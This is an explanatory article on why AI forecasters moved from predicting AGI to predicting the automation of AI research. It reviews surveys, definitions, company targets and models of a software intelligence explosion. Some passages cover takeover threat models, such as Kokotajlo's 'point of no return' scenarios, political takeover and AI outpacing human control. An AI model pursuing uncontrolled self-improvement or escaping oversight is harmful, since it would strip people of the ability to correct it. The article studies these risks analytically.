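# Why forecasters turned from AGI to the automation of AI research

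## What AGI forecasts ask, and why their answers differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. For decades, AI forecasters mostly asked when AGI would arrive. Some version of that question still appears in surveys of researchers, on forecasting websites and in expert panels, and the central answers on record in 2026 range from 2028 to 2098. Many forecasters and AI companies now ask first about a narrower event, the point at which AI can do the work of AI researchers, mainly because they expect it to set off rapid further progress. AGI had also been hard to forecast, in large part because of how it is defined.

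### What a milestone is for

A forecasting milestone is a future event that people choose to watch for. A useful one marks a change that matters, comes early enough for governments, companies or researchers to act, and leaves little room for argument about whether it has happened. Few candidates meet all three conditions. *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, lists the ways they fail. Researchers treated good chess as a sign of reasoning until programs played it well by mechanical search. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, passed the bar exam without the memory or reliability that practising law requires. A program called Racter was credited with a book as early as 1984, though probably no one would have published it if a person had written it.

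Measures based on real work shift as AI improves, though they seem safer than games and exams. Suppose forecasters track the share of open requests on public software projects that AI can resolve. Once AI can handle a certain kind of request, people will use it to clear those requests, leaving only the ones it cannot handle. The share therefore stays near zero however good AI becomes. Second Thoughts found only two milestones on its own list that seemed to avoid every such problem: top marks in the Putnam mathematics competition, and a robot doing the laundry in a house it has never seen.

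### One term, many bars

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wikipedia defines it as AI that matches or surpasses people across virtually all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's "most" is a lower bar than Wikipedia's "virtually all", but much economically valuable work is physical, and Wikipedia's definition covers only cognitive tasks.

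*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as a family of related concepts. Language models largely drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it. Some forecasters compare AI with a typical worker, and others with the best human experts. One group of researchers scores models on ten domains of human cognition, and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%.

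Surveys of AI researchers mostly use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The research organisation AI Impacts, which runs the largest series of these surveys, defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a far easier test. AI Impacts also uses the term "full automation of labour", which means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

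The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky introduced it in 2016 to mean AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is close to what people care about, but once they can measure such a change, most of the time to prepare for it has passed.

Sarma and colleagues sort these targets into three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Next, organisations use it widely. Finally, it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. AI Impacts told its respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so its questions concern the first stage, while transformative AI belongs to the third. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting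 different stages.

AI research here means all the work of developing better AI, both science and engineering. It covers having ideas, writing code, running experiments, preparing data, training models and analysing results. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and forecasters call it fast if it lasts months or a few years.

### The same forecasters, asked two questions

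One way to see how much a definition matters is to give the same forecasters two questions that differ only in the definition. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, comes close to doing this. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system, which Metaculus (2023) describes as a single unified piece of software, and another with harder criteria about the first "general AI system". According to the copy of the harder question in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the software must reliably pass a two-hour, adversarial Turing test, in which human judges try to tell it from a person. Participants may send images and audio as well as text.

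Metaculus's list of questions, in a copy from 26 July 2026, showed August 2028 for the first weakly general AI system and October 2032 for the first general one. The gap was much the same in copies from the spring, when *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* stood at 11 April 2028 and *When will the first general AI system be devised* stood at September 2032. Much the same crowd answers both questions, so the stricter list of tests for the general system adds about four years to the forecast.

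Four years is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast for either question. In October 2025, Metaculus's central estimate for the harder question was June 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

The AI Impacts surveys produced a much larger gap. In October 2023 the organisation surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, with a response rate of 15% (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put the HLMI question to one random subset, which gave 1,714 answers, and the question about full automation of labour to another, which gave 774 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They turned each person's answers into a probability curve over future years and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

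This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could take another 69 years to automate. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they do not know what explains it. They mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group, before answering the main question, had to estimate when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. That exercise may have made them think of jobs that are hard to automate, though nobody has shown that it did. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of people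 is an unlikely explanation.

The gap has turned up in every round of the survey:

| Answers collected | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from a survey of 1,580 researchers that AI Impacts published in September 2026, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underweights people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which it draws its names. The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared, so even the newest row records what researchers thought before the models of 2025 and 2026. Both dates have come closer since 2022, and their order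 has never changed.

### What definitions leave unexplained

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises the panel's spring 2026 survey, in which the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Metaculus's date is 2032, so the forecasts appear to disagree by 15 to 18 years about the same thing.

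However, the targets differ widely. The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and analysts but fell short in one other desk job would not qualify.

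The 2050 date is also conditional. The institute first asked panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this 80%. Assuming that it happens, panelists then estimated when, giving a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If one takes the medians at face value and multiplies them, the overall chance is only 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% between those two years, later than the headline date.

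Forecasters can disagree even when they answer the same precise question. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80% success, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement over AGI, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

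The form of the question affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their HLMI respondents for the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 50% and two other levels. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was by particular years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

An October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews found wide disagreement within the profession. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), Cybernews defined AGI for all of them as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Some 22% said AGI already exists and 24% said it could come within two years, while about half thought it still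 needs a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and the researchers may have disagreed partly because they interpreted "a wide range" differently.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The loose definition of AGI became a matter of public dispute in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

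Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a test on which the ARC Prize Foundation compares AI with people. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9%. The foundation confirmed that score for a set-up with memory-management features designed by OpenAI, and reported 62.7% on the standard set-up it uses to compare models. It called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but added, in a statement quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers one part of intelligence, the ability to reason about and adapt to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

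Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question by corporate decree. Marcus's complaint was that nobody had said what the claim meant, and he did not dismiss the model itself. In early comments that gleem relayed on a physics forum, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said that several reports suggested a genuine advance.

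Marcus himself faced the opposite charge, that he had raised the bar for AGI. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a comment from the market research firm Forrester, argues that he helped write a definition of AGI and then moved to a list of ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence. The term is loose enough to allow both a low bar, which can benefit a company, and a high one, which can benefit a sceptic.

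Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model of AI timelines shaped much of the field, had anticipated this. In January 2026 people were already arguing over whether an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, was AGI. Cotra thought it was not, since it could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, for example, but she did not find the argument very interesting. She tries to avoid the term "AGI", which she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, "practically begs to be watered down". She prefers to describe an extreme capability by the consequences that make it worth forecasting, and she thinks different purposes call for different milestones. In the newsletter she proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone, meaning AI systems that could keep themselves running and multiplying if every human died.

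### The argument for a different milestone

Forecasters who now ask first about the automation of AI research are concerned that it could sharply accelerate AI progress. Many people who build AI share this concern. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews held in 2025 with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, although the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

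The argument for making the automation of AI research the main milestone, rather than AGI, has four premises. If all of them hold, the decisive change begins before AGI arrives.

1. If AI did the work of AI research, AI would improve much faster than it does now.
2. The automation of that work has a point definite enough for people to forecast it and to judge afterwards whether it has come.
3. AI can reach that point before it matches people at most other kinds of work.
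4. The abilities that AI still lacked at that point, both in the rest of the economy and in the physical world, would follow soon after.

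## How research automation took AGI's place in forecasts

The first of these premises is much older than the forecasts that depend on it. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off runaway progress, but he meant one that surpassed people at everything. Over the next six decades other writers dropped parts of that requirement, and by 2025 some forecasters required little more than skill at AI research.

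### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1962) started from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If people could build that, he wrote, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense and, for slightly more money, "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage, Good expected "an explosive development in science".

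Good made his better-known argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would cause what he called an "intelligence explosion".

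This conclusion requires only that the machine be better than people at designing machines, which is a small part of the definition. A machine that was hopeless at law and poetry would start the same process, if a machine can be that good at design and that bad at other things. Good had a reason to begin with a machine that could do everything. He thought its designers would first have to learn more about the human brain, human thought or both, and much of his paper is about how the brain represents meaning and recalls memories. On that route, general intelligence comes first and skill at machine design comes with it.

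Around 2000 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reversed that order with his idea of "seed AI", a program that starts out fairly limited but can understand and rewrite its own code.

### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the turning point "crossover" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, quotes his definition of crossover as the point after which the system's own actions, rather than others' work on it, mainly drive its further improvement.

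Crossover depends on whether the AI or its human developers are doing most of the improving. In principle, an observer could check for it without first deciding whether the AI is generally intelligent, but Bostrom did not use it that way. On his curve of machine intelligence, AI passes human level first and reaches crossover later, with extra human interest and investment speeding up progress in between. The feedback loop takes hold only after crossover.

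The reading-group notes use Google to show why the loop takes so long to matter. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff spend only a couple of minutes a day searching the web, or about 0.5% of their working time. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products did nearly everything its staff needed, the same 10% gain might make them almost 10% more productive. Similarly, the loop becomes strong only when AI does most of the work of its own development. This is one reason later forecasters looked for a point at which AI does nearly all of the research.

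Some readers of the notes were already willing to drop the assumption of general intelligence. One commenter saw no particular reason why the first good optimiser of algorithms should be a full-blown AI with goals in the real world, since improving code is an abstract task that a program can perform on itself. Another suggested that a takeoff might not involve general intelligence at all. Neither said much about how such a system would work, but their comments show that the idea was circulating by 2014.

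### Drexler's bundle of tasks

Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, turned the idea into a full argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that improvements in AI come from research and development, which consists of many technical tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks depend on one another only loosely, and none of them requires competence at everything. Specialised AI tools can take them over one by one, making each round of improvement faster. In slides he presented in Puerto Rico that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate".

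Earlier accounts had mostly imagined one AI agent that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself. Drexler thought automated research might produce such an agent but did not need one. He thought putting the whole research process into one agent would make the engineering harder without improving the results. He also thought the usual picture was harmful, because people who believed an intelligence explosion required a self-improving agent could be complacent about everything that came before such an agent.

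Drexler's argument gives stronger support for the claim that AI research can be automated than for any claim about when. He reasoned that if people can automate any given set of human tasks, they can automate all the tasks of AI research. The same reasoning applies to the tasks of lawyers and plumbers, so it gives no reason to expect AI research to be automated before their work. It also leaves open whether some research tasks, such as deciding which ideas deserve a costly experiment, need the breadth that he wanted to do without.

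Events since then have only partly matched his account. The systems that now write code at AI companies are general-purpose language models, far broader than the specialised services he described. But companies use them much as he expected, giving separate research tasks to many copies while people direct the overall work.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Forecasters who wanted to avoid arguing over what counts as AGI could also define their target by its effect on the economy. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 work described transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever that was profitable. Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that both definitions relied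 on the wrong metric.

Kokotajlo wrote that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. New AI abilities could bring that point about after some delay. They could also speed up economic growth, but companies would first have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. The same abilities might not produce both effects, and the two delays might differ. Kokotajlo compared predicting AI from economic growth to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

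He listed eight ways in which the point of no return could come first. In one, an "R&D tool 'sonic boom'", AI tools improve AI tools so quickly that a series of better systems exists before the earlier ones have lifted world growth above 3% a year, and at least one of the later systems is dangerous.

Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still following its ancient trend and began to accelerate strongly only around 1850. He warned against relying on this analogy and accepted that the point of no return could also come years after growth had picked up.

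His essay did more to weaken the case for GDP than to support research automation, which appears in only one of its eight scenarios. The others include political takeover, persuasion tools and a cold war in which states hoard their best AI. He made research automation central to his forecasts only later.

### From all science to AI research

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* proposed a more specific target than his earlier "transformative AI". He called it PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", meaning AI that can do essentially everything people now do to speed up science and technology. He chose the term partly to avoid the associations of "AGI", and he thought something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history. He put the chance of AI this consequential at more than 10% by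 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

PASTA dropped the requirement that AI match people at teaching, management or law, but it still covered all of science. Biology and materials science depend on laboratories and physical trials, while AI research takes place mostly on computers. Forecasters who expect AI research to be automated first therefore have reason to forecast its date separately.

In his 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to automate all of them. He counted a task as automatable only if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. His simulation gave a median of 2.9 years for the general economy and 4.3 years for research on software and hardware.

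The figure for research is longer, even though Davidson assumed that research would be somewhat easier to automate, because the period it measures starts earlier. If research is much easier to automate, AI will already be able to do most of it by the time it can do 20% of the work in the general economy.

Davidson assumed this advantage and did not derive it from evidence. Allowing for the possibility that research is easier to automate had a moderate effect on his results, reducing the median takeoff from about four years to about three. Including automation at all made a larger difference. In his best-guess scenario, letting AI do part of the research and part of the work in the wider economy shortened takeoff from about 12 years to about 5. AGI remained the end point of his model, but how soon it came depended partly on how much research AI could do beforehand.

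Some later milestones were still broad. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a company much as a new remote employee does.

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, follows the automation of AI research up to superintelligence and does not include AGI among its milestones. The first major milestone is a "superhuman coder", which does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human programmers, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. Next comes a "superhuman AI researcher", which does the same for all the intellectual work of the field, including choosing experiments. The remaining milestones are a still better AI researcher and then superintelligence.

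Treating code as a separate milestone is practical because code is easier to test than judgement. It also assumes that the rest of AI research will follow soon after coding. Many researchers shared this assumption in 2025, when 17 of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed described a path from help with programming to autonomous research. One researcher at a leading company said that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D". However, 15 of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

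### Company targets and dated forecasts

In autumn 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had met the first goal, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

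OpenAI wrote this definition and judged whether it had met it. People at the company still set priorities, assess results and decide what to release, so the intern is far from full automation of AI research. OpenAI reports that its research organisation now logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. In June, the agents still logged less effort than the staff. These figures measure how much the agents work, which may be a poor guide to how much they discover.

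Days earlier OpenAI had left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. For research automation it had a written definition and a date.

Individual researchers have given dates as well. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave odds that AI would build its own successor without human involvement, The Decoder reported. In September more than 20 researchers published a paper that includes some tentative extrapolations, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. The researchers include Chan, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

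| Who gave the date | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, as a goal | Automated research intern | September 2026, met by its own account |
| AI 2027, as a scenario | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| AI 2027, as a scenario | Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 |
| OpenAI, as a goal | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Chan, Hinton and colleagues, as an extrapolation | AI could automate research projects that take months | Mid-2028 |
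| Jack Clark, as odds | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |

The dates are close together, but they do not confirm one another. A company's goal is what it is trying to achieve, and the company may have made it ambitious to motivate staff or investors. The AI 2027 dates belong to a single story, and some of its authors expected the milestones to come later. Clark's event is also much more demanding than OpenAI's intern, because people would have no part in it.

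Some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which AI helps improve AI, and others only for AI that does so with full autonomy, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the article that the first kind has been going on for years, because researchers use each generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic reported in the same month that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development on models, under human supervision, but it has not said how close Claude is to full autonomy.

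OpenAI has not committed to pursuing rapid self-improvement. The company wrote that it is not necessarily "an outcome we should pursue", and that the decision should depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices.

### Where AGI still comes first

Some forecasters now ask first when AI research will be automated, rather than when AGI will arrive. But Metaculus, AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute all still ask for AGI dates or something close to them, and AI companies still use the term, as the launch of Astra showed.

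Most of the writers behind this change know one another. Drexler worked at the institute Bostrom founded. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report, and Davidson thanked Karnofsky, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Christiano for their feedback on it. They disagreed about much, but they were reading and correcting each other's work. Their agreement that research automation matters is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

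By around the time of GPT-5's release in August 2025, journalists had taken up the idea. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* suggested that automating AI research "could be the most dangerous milestone yet". It quoted Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher who had recently moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. He thought that chatbots were starting to level off while progress in automating AI research continued, and that everyone would notice only when automated researchers began to automate the rest of the economy.

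Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own, and that fully automating AI research would be vastly harder. The first claim looked wrong a year later, when the leading companies were reporting agents that carry out research tasks lasting days. The second is still unresolved, since nobody has fully automated AI research.

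### What researchers said in interviews

The interviews by Field and colleagues are the best evidence of how far the change had spread within the profession. They took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Of the 25 participants, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

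Twenty participants ranked automated AI research among the gravest risks, usually because they thought it would speed up every other danger. One company researcher called it "a superset worry", and 17 participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

The company researchers and the academics disagreed about how likely this was. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path from current methods to automated research. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about the supply of computing power, but only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

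Participants explained the divide in several ways. Those at the companies had seen sceptical predictions fail repeatedly, and their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one PhD student said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in rapid progress also tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics added that companies have investors to impress. These explanations don't show which side is right, because experience inside a company may make its staff both better informed and more biased.

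The figure of 20 out of 25 is a poor estimate of opinion in the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only about one in seven took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops, some of them on self-improving models. The other ten came through professional contacts and recommendations. Although the interviewers also looked for critics, people who already found the subject important were more likely to be invited and probably more likely to accept.

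The team's analysis of the interviews adds some uncertainty. One person devised the categories, with no second reader to check them, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants' positions for the charts, including the one on risk. The interviewers also defined the technology broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. That requires much less than replacing the researchers, so a participant could fear automated research without expecting full automation.

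Forecasters may have a practical reason to watch research automation separately from AGI, because companies might automate research without releasing the system that does it. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system, so automating research with an internal system would not by itself count.

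The idea seems to have spread less outside Silicon Valley, although the evidence is thin. A professor from China told the interviewers that people there consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies care mainly about profitable applications. Participants with experience of Germany and the United Kingdom described similar scepticism.

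## How automating AI research could trigger rapid progress

The first premise depends on a feedback loop in software. Better AI finds better algorithms, which let the same chips run more and better AI researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025) isolated this loop in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by supposing that a company fully automates its AI research and then never receives another chip, so any further progress would have to come from software. They use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including a model's structure, the way developers train it, the data, and the tools they build around the finished model.

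### From thousands of researchers to millions

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. An AI that could do the same job would run on chips these companies already own, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies the companies could run. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models averaged about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

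The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models. If one cost a hundred times as much, the central figure would fall to 200,000, which is still far more researchers than any AI company employs.

Suppose this workforce discovers how to run the same model with half the computation. The company can then run twice as many copies on the same chips, and the larger workforce can look for further ways to reduce computation. If the discovery instead halves the computation needed for training, the company can use what it saves to train a more capable model, which gives it better researchers rather than more of them.

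AI already speeds up its own development on a small scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of large language models by 1%. People and AI together have made much larger gains. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because hardware has become cheaper. Chan and colleagues conclude that at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

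The feedback loop runs faster through software than through hardware because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Companies usually need years to design a better chip, produce it in volume and install it in data centres. Faster code or a better fine-tuning method can go into use almost as soon as someone has tested it. Eth and Davidson assume a fixed supply of chips, though they expect it to keep growing, so rapid progress would probably be easier to reach than their assumption implies.

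### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A growing workforce may not speed up progress, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Economists express the balance between these two effects as the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Let *R* be all the research effort so far and *S* the efficiency of the software. Then

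*S* = *R*^*r*

If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple before efficiency doubles.

Under full automation, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so the effort added each month grows in proportion to *S*. Each new doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the previous one, but a workforce twice the size supplies it. It therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go as follows:

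| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 |

Above 1, the loop accelerates. Below 1, the workforce keeps growing but the discoveries get harder faster than it grows, and progress slows.

The calculation generously assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work, so that two million get exactly twice as much done as one million, and that they never run short of computing power for their experiments.

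It also counts researchers without accounting for how good they are. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that such models describe a "labour explosion" rather than an explosion of intelligence. He treats them as something like a lower bound, since a company could also use its automated researchers to make the AI smarter. The extra intelligence could matter a great deal if many mediocre researchers cannot replace one brilliant one, but nobody knows how to convert a gain in intelligence into a number of extra researchers.

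### What the estimates of r are worth

Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which Ho and Whitfill wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. For each of three subfields (computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models), Ho and Whitfill compared existing estimates of growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort.

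Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% range for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, and the ranges for the other two subfields begin at 0.73 and 0.38, easily low enough for the loop to fade.

Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. They compared the growth of these two inputs with that of software efficiency over the same period. Their figures imply an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

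Chan and colleagues used the estimates based on papers to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. In their formula, *r* is λ divided by β, where λ measures how much faster discoveries come when there are more researchers and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes each doubling of efficiency take about 76% as long as the one before. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace for training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

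The λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, although real researchers duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than its parts. If one keeps the ratio and sets λ to 1, each doubling takes about 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. The result is therefore not very sensitive to λ alone, but it is very sensitive to *r*, because the acceleration never starts if *r* is below 1.

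The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace of progress and leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of AI researchers to a few thousand human ones.

Flaws in the data behind *r* could make estimates of it too low or too high. A count of language papers leaves out relevant work in other subfields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique that owes much to computer vision. Counting academic work more fully would probably raise *r*, since academic research has grown more slowly than research at companies. However, software improved while computing power was also growing very fast. Some of the gains may have depended on that growth, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

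The formula itself is another source of doubt, because economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and here it has to describe a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude. It puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, which implies that an enormous workforce would make enormous progress almost instantly, and nobody believes that. The estimates make an accelerating loop plausible but fall well short of showing that *r* is above 1.

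### Whether computing power for experiments runs short

Researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which requires scarce chips. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. This is the most common objection to the software feedback loop, and probably the most serious.

How much automating AI research would speed up progress depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by designing better experiments and discarding poor ideas early. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps the pace of research, however many researchers there are.

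A standard formula shows where the ceiling lies. Let *K* be computing power for experiments and *L* the amount of research labour, with equal weights:

*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

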